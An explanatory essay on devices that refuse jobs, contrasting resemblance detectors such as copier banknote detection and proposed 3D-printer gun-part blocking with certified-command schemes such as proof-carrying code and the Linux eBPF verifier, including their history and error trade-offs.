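# Devices that recognize prohibited content and devices that require certified safe commands

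## Two ways a device can refuse a command

Many machines that copy or make things contain software that can refuse a job. Photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, using technology that the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a body of 36 central banks and note-printing authorities, supports. Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders for toxin genes, and in 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to make 3D printers refuse to print gun parts. All of these depend on a detector, a program that judges whether an input resembles something on a list or in a learned class of forbidden things. Engineers have also worked on a different kind of device, which acts only on certified commands. A certified command arrives with a certificate, which is evidence the device can check that the command meets a stated rule.

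A 3D printer in a small workshop might receive a job to print a bracket, a flat block with a short tube through it to hold a pipe. The printer's software could compare the bracket with a library of gun parts and stop if the match is close. Or it could check the movements in the job and print only if they all keep the print head inside the area where it can safely travel. The first method refuses jobs that resemble something forbidden, while the second refuses jobs that haven't been shown to be safe. The bracket could well fail the first check, since some gun parts look roughly like a tube on a block, and then pass the second. A real gun part would also pass the second check, because the print head moves no more dangerously when printing a gun.

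### The default and the evidence

Arguments about such checks often confuse two separate design choices. The first is the default. A "run unless flagged" device acts on every command that no detector flags, while a "refuse unless cleared" device acts on a command only after it passes a check. Both defaults are used on office computers. *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, a fact sheet from the US National Security Agency, contrasts the usual policy of operating systems, which lets people run any program they choose, with a policy that permits a limited approved set and blocks the rest. *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, by Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, recommends such lists as a way to stop malware, among other things. An administrator who keeps an approved list does not need to know in advance what new malware will look like.

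The two defaults behave alike as long as the check returns an answer. They differ when it returns none, for example because the connection to the library is down or the check's designers never thought of this sort of file. Security engineers have favored refusal since the 1960s because users complain about a wrongful refusal the same day, whereas a wrongful permission looks like normal operation and may never be discovered.

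The other choice is what kind of evidence the device uses, and the most familiar kind is resemblance. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) describes the plan for printers, in which software would compare every design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject similar ones. In the article, Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compares this to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

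A trusted party's signature is a different kind of evidence. The signer examines the command, or the person who wrote it, and attaches a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone changes the command. By checking the number, the device can confirm only that the signer approved the command, so the protection is as good as the signer's judgment.

A proof, which needs no signer, is a chain of logical steps showing that the command meets a specification, the exact written statement of what a safe command must satisfy. The device needs only a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step but doesn't have to find the proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that devices such as drones and DNA synthesizers should check signatures or proofs before they act. It stresses that checking a proof is much simpler than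 finding one, which can be notoriously hard. One general-purpose checker for mathematical proofs is only 300 lines of code. Computer scientists had applied the idea to software in 1996 under the name proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the receiver's safety policy.

Ordinary Linux computers use a similar scheme. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault could crash the whole machine. According to the kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier*, the kernel's verifier first follows every possible path through the program, simulating each instruction and recording what kind of value each storage slot holds. The kernel works out for itself whether the program is safe instead of receiving a proof with it, but the program must still be shown to be safe rather than judged by what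 it resembles.

| Default | Resemblance | Trusted signature or approval | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run unless flagged | A photocopier that copies anything until it detects a banknote | | |
| Refuse unless cleared | A 3D printer under New York's law, which waits for a detector to clear each file | A work computer that starts only the programs its administrator has approved | A Linux computer that loads an eBPF program only after checking every path through it |

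Two cells are empty because signatures and proofs are reasons to permit a job, and a device that permits every job by default has little use for them. Such a device could in principle refuse only the jobs that come with a proof of harm, but nobody would attach that proof to their own job.

New York's printer is the odd case in the table. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "blocking technology" as measures that keep a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or illegal firearm parts. This default is as strict as the one for eBPF programs, but the printer checks files as a photocopier does, by looking for a resemblance to known prohibited content. Unscanned files do not print, but a gun part that resembles nothing in the detector's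 library is still cleared. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that California's version exempts existing machines and cannot take full effect until a standards body acts.

### Who pays for the mistakes

A check makes a false positive when it stops a harmless command and a false negative when it lets a forbidden one through. Detectors make both errors, and their designers can reduce one by accepting more of the other, by changing how close a match has to be. ABC News notes that more aggressive detection is likely to block more unintended items.

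Because forbidden jobs are rare, even an accurate detector can stop far more harmless jobs than forbidden ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred of every million print jobs are gun parts and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of gun parts and 99% of harmless objects. It catches 99 of the gun parts and misses one, but it also stops 9,999 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. It might still be worth having if a person could review each alarm quickly and cheaply. Without that review, it blocks people who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the printer laws, expects them to include makers of film props, children's toys and decorative models. The people hurt by a false negative usually have no connection to the printer.

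Requiring proof shifts errors heavily toward false positives. A command can be safe and still lack a proof, either because nobody has found one or because the checking method is too coarse to establish that the command is safe. For example, the eBPF verifier rejected a program that checked that a number was at most 499, then safely used a copy of it to select a position in a 501-byte table. The verifier did not apply the earlier check to the copy, so its recorded range for the copy went up to 511, past the end of the table, and the kernel refused the program.

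That case comes from *bpf*, a set of changes to Linux that Hao Sun proposed in November 2025. Under the proposal, when the verifier can't establish that a program is safe, it writes out the exact condition that would have to hold for the program to be safe. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of the condition, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof line by line. The kernel never has to trust the solver, which matters because solvers of this type have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. Of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, 403 passed once they came with proofs, and the largest proofs took about three seconds to check. Most of the rejected programs were therefore safe, and the kernel had refused them because its own analysis was too weak to show it.

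The burden of such refusals falls on developers. *Rex*, a 2025 paper that offers another way to write kernel extensions, attributes the problem to programmers assuming that code is safe if it follows the rules of their programming language, when the verifier may still reject it under its own rules. According to Sun, developers usually have to rewrite much of the code by trial and error. This is a real burden, but unlike the victim of a false negative, developers know that something has gone wrong and have a motive to fix it.

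A device that requires proof of safety can still produce false negatives by accepting dangerous commands. If the checker is sound, every command that passes satisfies the specification, but the specification may omit a hazard or describe the machine wrongly. When a device requires a signature instead, a careless signer may approve something dangerous, or a slow and expensive one may never review a small workshop's harmless part.

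### From design file to moving motor

A print job starts as a design file. The common STL format describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles and records nothing about the object's purpose. Braun (2026), in *Print Blocking Won't Work*, explains that software then cuts the model into many flat slices and generates motion instructions from them. The result is G-code, called "geometric code" in the US state laws. It lists the movements and settings that a 3D printer follows to add material or a milling machine follows to cut it away. In an example from Microchip's *Background*, X10 Y20 sends the tool to position 10 along one axis and 20 along another.

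Klipper's *Code overview*, the documentation for a widely used printer-control program, describes what happens next. Software on a small host computer converts a G1 command, the ordinary instruction to move, into a move with a definite start, end and speed. A routine written for the printer's mechanical layout then checks the move and can reject it with an error. Moves that pass join a queue. The software uses the upcoming moves in the queue to decide how fast each move should begin and end, and divides each one into periods of acceleration, constant speed and braking. It calculates the time of every motor step and sends the schedule to a microcontroller, a simple chip on the printer's circuit board, normally at least a tenth of a second before the first step is due. The chip turns the motor by emitting one electrical pulse per step.

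A check can be placed at any of these points, and its position determines what information is available to it. The design file describes the whole object, so it gives a detector the most information, but the same file may go to many different printers and doesn't specify how any of them will move. G-code describes the object only as thousands of short strokes, so a detector must rebuild the shape before comparing it with anything. The New York State Senate text covers both design files and G-code. When Klipper checks a single move, the exact destination of the print head is available but the object's shape is not. Later stages contain only pulses and times.

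A detector or a proof checker fails if the machine's owner can remove it. Schneier's *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026) compares print blocking to the digital locks on music and films, which also try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing specific things. To guard against removal, Tegmark and Omohundro want their proof checkers inside hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering.

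### Harm in the command and harm in the use

An engineer can identify some harms from the command alone. MASSO's *Soft & Hard Limits*, part of the manual for a machine controller, explains how an operator enters the width, depth and height of the working area so that the controller can determine whether a program will move outside it. The rule consists only of a minimum and a maximum for each axis. Anyone may read it, and its result does not depend on who owns the machine or what is on the workbench.

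Even this simple rule depends on an accurate record of the machine's position. The limits are measured from a fixed zero that the machine establishes at startup, while the G-code is measured from a zero chosen for the current workpiece, so the controller has to convert one into the other. If the machine's recorded position is wrong, the tool can hit something even when the arithmetic is correct. A proof about movement is only as good as the description of the machine it relies on, but engineers can at least measure the machine and correct that description.

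Other harms depend on what the product is for. The New York State Senate text counts a part as illegal if its maker "designed and intended" it to make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, but G-code does not record intent. Techdirt's *California's 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* (2026) lists pipes, tubes, blocks, brackets and gears among the legitimate objects that share geometry with gun parts, and EFF adds repair parts and tools. Both are campaigning against the laws, and neither list shows how often a well-built detector would confuse these objects with gun parts. Still, two people can send a printer nearly identical files for entirely different purposes, and better analysis of the geometry will not reveal which purpose each person has.

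This limits what certified commands can do. Someone can write and publish a specification and require a proof when the harm is evident in the device's movement, but a proof about the command can't establish how the customer will use the result. A legislature could instead write a specification in terms of shape, such as a ban on tubes of certain proportions, and a device could verify compliance with mathematical rigor. That would still be a resemblance test, and it would stop the same brackets.

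A signature can do more here, because the signer can look beyond the file and find out who wants the part and why. But requiring one adds a gatekeeper, with delays and fees, to a tool that people buy so they can make things without asking anyone. Supporters of the detector have a fair case, because even an imperfect detector will stop some gun parts, while a proof that the print head stays within its limits will stop none. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told ABC News that geometric search is already mature and in use.

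## Banknote detection in copiers and image software, from the 1990s

Central banks have been getting banknote detectors into ordinary office machines since the 1990s. They have two advantages over designers of other detectors, because they design the forbidden object themselves and hardly anyone defends a right to make convincing copies of it. The results are nevertheless hard to judge, since the central banks keep the detection criteria secret and there are no public figures on how much counterfeiting the detectors have prevented. The central banks also failed to get a European law that would have made the detectors compulsory.

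### From the note to the machine

Issuers at first relied on the design of the note. Steven Murdoch's *Software detection of banknote images* (2006) describes fine patterns that produce visible bands in a low-resolution copy. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when a scanner takes too few samples to capture closely spaced lines. Scanners with higher resolution avoid it.

Color copiers let people make good reproductions in ordinary offices. According to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, the central banks of the G10 countries set up a Special Study Group on Modern Reproduction Technologies in the early 1990s. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) grew out of that group. In its *Report on the legal protection of banknotes* (1999), the European Central Bank (ECB) doubted that even extremely rapid progress in banknote security could keep up with copiers, so it wanted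 copiers that would not copy banknotes.

Japanese firms in a single trade association made virtually all advanced color copiers, so central banks could negotiate voluntary agreements on banknote detection with the association. The European Central Bank judged that such agreements had worked for high-quality copiers because so few companies made them. Singapore instead banned imports of photocopiers without anti-counterfeiting devices from May 1, 1997. No EU member state had a comparable law in 1999.

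Personal computers were a harder problem. In January 2004, a Bank of Canada official told a reporter that counterfeiting had grown over the previous five or six years and that counterfeiters had moved from offset presses to inkjet printers, according to the bank's internal memo *Media Enquiry regarding CDS* (2004). The Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) shows that the G10 governors had already authorized work on a system to deter counterfeiting with PCs and called on the industry to support it.

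This time the central banks needed the makers of scanners, printers and image software as well as a handful of copier companies. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the banks offered their detection code to the industry for free. In fiscal 2003, the Federal Reserve alone budgeted $2.9 million for research on deterring counterfeiting.

### Five small circles

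Copiers and image software use different detectors, though press reports at the time often confused them. The copier detector became public first, through Markus Kuhn's *The EURion Constellation* (February 2002), a single page from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. Kuhn explained that modern color copiers look for a simple arrangement of five small circles, which appeared on many banknotes, including pounds, German marks and euros.

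The circles are usually yellow, but some notes have green or orange ones. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so a circle that looks faint to a person shows up clearly in the blue channel of a scanned image. According to Kuhn, a machine can find the circles with a matched filter, which compares each area of the image with a template and responds strongly where they match. The machine then checks whether the circles form the characteristic pattern.

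Banknote designers worked the pattern into the artwork. An *Observer* article, reprinted in Financial Cryptography's *New public DRM technique from the Central Banks* (2004), describes circles disguised as musical notes on the £20 note, placed among the stars on euro notes, and used as the zeros in a background of small numbers on the new $20 note.

The pattern works as a "do not copy" label, and the copier doesn't need to recognize anything else about the note. In a comment that Financial Cryptography also reprints, the security researcher Richard Clayton reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet made one copier signal that it had found currency. The blog's author suggested, half-jokingly, that people put the circles on their logos and holiday photographs to prevent copying.

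A label of this kind lets a copier detect banknotes without a library of the world's designs, and copiers already in offices can detect a new note if it carries the circles. But a copier that checks only for the label can't distinguish a banknote from a blank page with the label on it. The false positive in Clayton's example follows from this rule, and adjusting the detector's sensitivity would not remove it.

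### A watermark in the artwork

The detector for computers, scanners and home printers is the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). Digimarc, an Oregon company, built it around a digital watermark, a pattern of slight variations that software can detect but people normally don't notice. Mitchell explains that the central banks embed the watermark in the note's artwork. When a user tries to reproduce a protected note, the system stops the process and shows a message directing the user to a website about the rules for copying money.

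The central banks have not disclosed how the detector works, but the textbook method of watermark detection shows why a planted mark is useful. Suppose the mark makes each of 40,000 points in a picture one unit lighter or darker, in a pattern available to the detector, while ordinary detail varies by about 20 units from point to point. The mark is too faint to detect at any single point, so the detector measures how well each point agrees with the expected change and averages the results. Ordinary detail mostly cancels out in the average, which is near 0 for an unmarked picture and near 1 for a marked one, with a typical error of 20 divided by the square root of 40,000, or 0.1.

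A threshold of 0.5 would then lie five typical errors from either value. If the points varied independently and nothing damaged the mark, the detector would be wrong about once in 3.5 million pictures, marked or unmarked. Real scans of worn notes are messier, and nobody outside the program can say how close the CDS comes to this ideal. Still, a detector that must test whether one shape resembles another has far less repeated evidence to combine.

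According to Route Fifty, the system first appeared in Adobe's image editor Photoshop CS in October 2003, and the banking group asked Adobe not to publicize it. The Bank of Canada memo says the news got out when a user who had been following the subject on Adobe's online forum contacted Ted Bridis, an Associated Press reporter, who then called the central banks. Two months later, the Bank for International Settlements officially announced the system in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004), which described it as voluntary and said users would notice no difference in how their products performed.

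Some users had already noticed the feature. The *Observer* reported that Photoshop customers were angry to find no mention of it in the documentation and worried that it would interfere with artistic work or report them to the police. According to both the announcement and later statements, the system cannot track anyone. The same article described several ways that machines respond to a banknote. Some printers produced about an inch of the image and then a web address, while some copiers put out a blank sheet. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard were working on a printer that would shift colors close to those of currency, so that the copy would be visibly wrong.

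### Why banknotes suit a detector

Central banks can change banknotes to suit a detector, whereas most detectors have to work on prohibited objects as they are. This influenced which technology the banks chose. *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential draft of questions and answers that EFF has published, gives the experts' reasons for selecting the system. They could easily incorporate it into banknotes, use it on the notes of many countries and hope to deploy it widely in the PC industry.

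A counterfeiter also has little freedom to change the design, because a forged note is worth something only if it looks like a real one. Resemblance is therefore close to being the harm itself, whereas a bracket or tube's resemblance to a gun part is only a clue to what its owner might do.

The planted mark also eases the problem of rare offenses, because harmless pictures don't contain the central banks' mark by accident. In the earlier illustration, a detector that was wrong about 1% of harmless print jobs stopped 9,999 harmless jobs in every million printed. With the idealized watermark's error rate, it would usually stop none.

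A planted mark protects only notes that carry it, and the draft answers cover the new $20 note but include a refusal to discuss future designs. Central banks replace designs slowly. In 2004 the ECB was planning its second series of euro notes for the end of the decade, according to Business Recorder (2004). Old scanners and old copies of image software also still work without the detector. The draft describes the effort as a long-term program that would be fully effective only once its measures were in wide use.

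The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the CDS as one layer of protection among several, alongside the visible features that people check by hand. If the detector fails to block a copy, a cashier may still notice that the paper feels wrong. A missed detection therefore does less harm, so the designers could let some notes through to avoid blocking honest users.

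### What outside testing found

Steven Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) is an initial analysis of the currency detector in Photoshop and Jasc's Paint Shop Pro, another image editor. Without access to the algorithm, Murdoch generated test images automatically, presented them to the software and recorded which ones it treated as currency.

Murdoch's first result was that the software does not rely on the five circles that copiers look for, and probably doesn't consider them at all. Many people, including the *Observer*'s reporter, had thought that it looked for them. The two editors behaved so similarly that they appeared to contain the same detection code, and a label inside that code pointed to Digimarc. Later news reports confirmed the company's role.

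Murdoch also could not produce a false positive, and concluded that the designers had tuned the software to err toward false negatives. The study was small and early and covered only two programs, and failing to find a false positive does not establish how often they occur among the many pictures that people edit. But Adobe supported the conclusion when it said that the central banks had proposed versions before the one in Photoshop CS, and that these were turned down because they flagged too many harmless images.

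Adobe's refusal mattered because adoption was voluntary, so the central banks had to offer a detector that companies would tolerate. A software maker loses customers when it blocks their legitimate work and gains almost nothing when it catches a forger, while the central banks have the opposite incentives. The freedom to refuse protected users better than any published standard did, and a legal mandate would have removed much of the companies' bargaining power.

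According to Murdoch, Adobe and Jasc told users that they had received neither the source code nor the details of the algorithm. The companies could test the detector and reject it, but they could not inspect the rule their own products applied. This was a weakness of the arrangement, because they had to trust the central banks about anything that testing would not reveal.

### The argument over secret criteria

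Central banks kept more than the algorithm secret. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to tell Route Fifty how many companies were using the code, citing confidentiality agreements. The Bank of Canada refused to discuss the technology, the companies taking part or their share of the market. In the draft questions and answers, the reply to a question about what stops color copiers from reproducing dollars is a refusal to comment, although Kuhn had by then described the circles in public.

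There is a reasonable case for keeping the criteria secret. The draft answers claim only that the CDS raises "the cost, time, and visibility" of counterfeiting with a PC. Someone tempted to print a few twenties at home probably won't study signal processing first, so a secret that a well-equipped laboratory could uncover may still work against that person. Central banks would gain little from publishing the criteria, and doing so would show serious forgers exactly what to avoid.

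A banknote detector also has nothing to keep secret except its test, which is the same for everyone. Anyone who knew the test completely could work out in advance whether it would flag a given image. The designers of a password system can publish how it works because each user's password remains private.

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must not depend on a secret design, because the enemy may capture it. The modern form of his principle is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known. Kerckhoffs also wanted the key to be easy to change. Designs leak sooner or later, and replacing a leaked key is much quicker than replacing a whole system.

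The banknote detector does poorly by that standard. If it depends on a secret key, every copy of the software has to contain the key in some form, and the central banks expected tens of millions of protected devices to be in use by the end of 2003. The banks also can't change the mark quickly, because it is printed on money. The European Central Bank's *Annual Report 2004* lists 9.7 billion euro notes in circulation at the end of that year. New software would still have to recognize the old mark for as long as people could spend the old notes.

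Users can also learn about a detector's rule through normal use, by seeing which images it accepts or rejects. One result reveals very little, but an owner can test as many images as they like. Murdoch's study shows that an outsider can learn a lot from these results alone. The software's response times also suggested that it ran a series of tests, which became more thorough when earlier ones were inconclusive.

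Secrecy also burdens people who have no interest in forging money, such as a designer who can't find out why a picture was refused. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group states that independent third parties have tested the CDS and confirmed that it does not affect privacy, but its answer does not name the testers or give their results. Users therefore have to accept the claim on trust, though it may well be true.

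Secrecy seems to have given the central banks some time. The press knew about the detector within three months of the release of Photoshop CS, and outside testing had established its general behavior within a year, but Murdoch still described the exact method as not publicly known in 2006. That may have been enough for a system aimed at casual counterfeiters. Designers of gun-part detectors also choose secrecy when they restrict access to a library of gun files. By contrast, a rule that commands must provably satisfy can be public, because knowing the rule does not make an unsafe command safe.

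### Lawful copies and open-source software

The detector also stops people who are allowed to reproduce banknotes. The European Central Bank said that what it called innocent reproduction occurred mainly in advertising and the press, and acknowledged that such pictures might encourage people to use cash. In 1999 every EU member state except Italy allowed some reproduction of its own notes, and Italy had just changed its complete ban to allow reproductions of euro notes that met the European rules.

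Nine countries regulated the size of a banknote copy. Others had rules about its material, its color or whether it had one side or two, and five considered its purpose. The European Central Bank then wrote common rules for the euro and published them in the EU's official journal. Its later rules (European Central Bank, 2013) have the same basic aim of providing a minimum level of protection so that the public can distinguish a reproduction from a real note.

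The detector does not apply these rules. When someone opens a picture in an image editor, the software cannot determine whether the final copy will be on one side of a poster or both sides of a banknote-sized sheet. It can only determine whether the picture appears to contain a protected note, so a magazine designer who has followed every published condition may get the same refusal as a forger.

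In their 2004 announcement, the central banks promised that where the technology restricted copying, the responsible authority would supply images of the notes under its own requirements. A Federal Reserve email that EFF has published directed the public to the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing to download images of the new notes. This arrangement works tolerably well because each kind of note has one issuer, which is easy to find and has an interest in answering requests. But lawful users have to go through a gatekeeper for something the law already permits.

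Open-source software posed a more basic difficulty, because anyone may study its source code, change it and build a new version. The central banks were distributing a component whose workings they wanted to hide, and publishing its code would have revealed them. If a developer added the component without its source code, part of the program would no longer be open, and users could still build the program without that part.

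In June 2004, when a European mandate looked likely, the opening post of Slashdot's *Mandatory Banknote Detection Code?* asked how a requirement for black-box code could apply to open-source programs at all. John Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF, responded by proposing two filters for GIMP, a free image editor, as a protest. One would display a small symbol when it detected a banknote pattern and do nothing else. The other would add the pattern to any picture so that Photoshop would refuse it. Clayton pointed out that the second filter would not work, because Photoshop did not check for the circles.

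Gilmore argued that software is a form of expression, and that free countries would have to decide whether they could ban it. A law covering all image software would have forced that decision, but the voluntary system avoided it. Companies that sold closed software could accept the detector under a confidentiality agreement, and open-source developers could ignore it.

### The European mandate that did not arrive

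The idea of requiring banknote detection by law predates the CDS. The European Central Bank's *Legal protection of euro banknotes* (1998) announced a recommendation that the bank's governing council had adopted the day before, on July 7, 1998. Among other measures, the council called for European legislation and an international convention to make detection devices compulsory in color copiers and in any machinery capable of graphic reproduction. The requirement would have covered imports as well as machines made in the EU.

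The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, responded cautiously. In a footnote to *Protection of the Euro* (1998), dated two weeks later, it promised to examine the recommendation in detail. The Commission warned that color photocopying had increased the danger from small-scale criminals, but the priorities it listed were training, information systems, cooperation between authorities, and criminal penalties.

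The central banks also had doubts about legislation. The working group behind the ECB's 1999 report realized that a law would be technically difficult to write, could soon become obsolete, and would be hard to enforce and easy for counterfeiters to overcome. It might serve more as a statement of determination than as an effective tool. The ECB still wanted a law. It believed that legislation should supplement voluntary agreements, which had succeeded where production was highly concentrated, and it feared that separate national rules would disrupt the single market.

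By 2004 the central banks had a working system for computers, and the ECB tried again. It had completed a consultation by January, and in June the *Observer* reported that legislation would be drafted by the end of the year. In August the ECB said in its monthly bulletin, as reported by *Business Recorder*, that it wanted EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to include the system.

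The proposal then received less attention. In the European Central Bank's annual report for 2004, the section on counterfeit deterrence covers cooperation agreements, training for professional cash handlers and a center that the bank hosted to test new reproduction equipment, but not the proposed law. The bank's *Annual Report 2005* also omits the law, though it describes growing deployment of deterrence systems, which had given the testing center much more work. Grahnlaw's *Euro banknotes and coins If* (2008), a survey of the legal framework by Ralf Grahn, lists regulations, recommendations and agreements with police organizations, none of which requires image software or printers to contain a detector.

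The mandate appears to have lapsed without a formal public rejection. One plausible reason is that voluntary adoption was spreading fast enough to weaken the case for a law. Another is that the objections from 1999 applied even more strongly to computers than to copiers. In its published answers, the CBCDG still describes adoption as voluntary, but adds that some countries are considering legislation, import restrictions or preferences in government purchasing.

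The EU did impose detection on banks and other professional cash handlers. Under a framework that the ECB published in January 2005, they had to check the euro notes they received from customers before passing them on to other customers. Notes for bank cash machines had to go through equipment that the national central banks had tested. This "refuse unless cleared" rule had practical advantages over a rule for printers. Regulators already knew who the banks were, and a bank's checking machine examines the physical note, including features that no image file contains.

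### The system in 2026

The voluntary program has lasted, and the CBCDG has grown from 27 members when it announced the system in 2004 to 36 now. Members include the central banks of Australia, Japan, South Africa, Turkey and the United States, but not those of China, India or Brazil. The central banks have never published a full list of the notes that carry the mark or the machines that check for it, and membership does not show which ones do.

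Digimarc still maintains the technology. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the central banks used an option to extend their contract in December 2022, two years early, and it now runs to December 31, 2029. The company claims the system protects hundreds of billions of banknotes. The contract brought in 41% of Digimarc's 2025 revenue of $33.9 million (Digimarc, 2026), or roughly $14 million, after the central banks cut their budget for the program by $1.8 million.

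Digimarc and the central banks depend on each other. Digimarc had 110 full-time employees at the end of 2025 and lost $32.3 million that year. In August 2026 Digimarc (2026) reported another quarterly loss and $8.8 million in cash and securities, and its chief executive cited the central banks' trust as evidence that its technology is good. The central banks would find it harder to replace Digimarc because the detection criteria are secret; if they were public, other companies could build compatible detectors.

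Twenty-two years after the announcement, it remains unclear how much counterfeiting the system prevents. The ECB's counts of counterfeit euro notes cover the period when the CDS was spreading through new software and equipment. The European Central Bank's *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2006) gives these half-yearly totals:

| Half-year | Counterfeit euro notes |
|---|---|
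| First half of 2003 | 231,000 |
| Second half of 2003 | 312,000 |
| First half of 2004 | 307,000 |
| Second half of 2004 | 287,000 |
| First half of 2005 | 293,000 |
| Second half of 2005 | 286,000 |
| First half of 2006 | 300,000 |

The number of counterfeits hardly changed after the system became public, but the number of genuine notes grew. Counterfeits per million genuine notes therefore fell from about 33 per half-year in 2004 to about 30 in the first half of 2006. That decline is too small and has too many possible causes to credit to the detector.

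The flat totals don't show that the detector failed, either. Adoption was gradual and began before the announcement, so the totals can't be divided cleanly into periods before and after the detector. They also combine notes from home printers with notes from professional presses, which the CDS was not built to stop, and include only the counterfeits that someone caught. Without the system, the totals might have risen sharply as good printers became cheap, or they might have stayed much the same.

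The central banks could get stronger evidence from their own records. The ECB's Counterfeit Monitoring System, which Grahnlaw describes, stores technical and statistical data on counterfeit euro notes from across the EU. Analysts could use such data to compare home-printed copies of notes that carry the mark with those of older notes that do not. If the detector works, forgers with ordinary printers should have shifted toward the unmarked designs. In its public answers, the CBCDG credits its technologies with reducing losses from counterfeits, but it does not provide this comparison.

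## Programs that carry their own safety proof, from 1996

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, described a check in which the receiving machine publishes in advance exactly what it will accept. Central banks, by contrast, keep their detection criteria secret. Some programs run much faster inside an operating system's kernel, but a faulty or hostile program there can damage everything else on the computer. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) showed how a kernel could accept a program from a stranger with a guarantee that it would stay within the rules. Necula and Lee called the method proof-carrying code.

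### From published policy to running program

The receiver first writes and publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, which amounts to "this program never breaks the rules". It also lists the axioms and steps of reasoning that a proof may use. Finally, it specifies what the kernel guarantees about the state of the machine when the program starts, such as which memory addresses it will pass to the program.

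Necula and Lee defined "safe" by describing an imaginary processor. It behaves like the DEC Alpha, the chip they were using, except that it tests every memory access before carrying it out and stops if the access isn't allowed. A program is safe if it would never stop in this way. The real Alpha doesn't make these tests, but it can run a program safely without them if someone has proved beforehand that every test would succeed.

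The sender writes a program and applies the published procedure, working backward from the last instruction and adding a condition for each read and write. In one of the paper's examples, the kernel keeps a tag and a data value for each user. A program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. For a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data, the resulting statement is roughly that both values are readable, and that the data is writable whenever the tag is not zero. The program tests the tag before it writes, so the statement is true. The sender uses a theorem prover to find a proof and attaches it to the program.

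When the package arrives, the kernel recomputes the logical statement from the program it received and checks that the attached proof proves that statement. If someone alters the program on the way, its statement will almost always change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program is also safe. After a successful check, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

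Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C code. They considered the method simple enough that programmers who distrusted this checker could write their own. The checker confirmed the proof for the tag example in 1.4 milliseconds.

### The packet-filter experiment

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee chose packet filters. These are small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. A filter runs for every packet, so its speed matters. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, which guarantees that it finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the Alpha's assembly language, with these results:

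| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Program and proof together (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The theorem prover, which its makers called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without help. Sometimes it could not finish until a programmer added a fact of arithmetic.

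Necula and Lee then ran 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network through these filters and through equivalents built in three other ways. The filters with proofs ran about ten times faster than the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets a filter one instruction at a time and tests each memory access. They ran about 25% faster than filters that used software fault isolation, which inserts extra memory checks into a program. They were also faster than filters written in a safe subset of the programming language Modula-3.

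Checking the proof takes time, which offsets these gains at first. The TCP filter made up that time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

The comparison with fault isolation is the most informative, because both versions started from the same hand-written code and differed mainly in the checks that fault isolation added. The Modula-3 result also depends on how well one compiler handled packets. The four test programs were short, had no loops, and were written by the method's inventors, so they were an easy test of whether ordinary programmers could produce proofs.

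Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But the theorem prover could not find the conditions that stayed true each time the loop repeated, so they had to write those by hand.

### A tool on a 200 mm axis

The missing part was a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. With an invariant, a checker can check a loop without following every pass.

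Suppose a tool starts at 20 mm along an axis and a program moves it forward 15 mm ten times. The machine's published rule is that the tool must stay between 0 and 200 mm. The sender supplies the program with the invariant "position = 20 + 15k, with k at most 10", where k is the number of moves so far. The checker confirms three things:

1. Before any move, k is 0 and the formula gives 20 mm, which is where the tool starts.
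2. If the tool is at 20 + 15k and has a move left to make, the move takes it to 20 + 15k + 15. That equals 20 + 15(k + 1), so the formula still holds with k one higher, and k is still at most 10.
3. The formula never gives less than 20 mm or more than 20 + 15 × 10 = 170 mm, so the tool stays inside the limits.

A loop of ten thousand tiny moves would need the same three checks.

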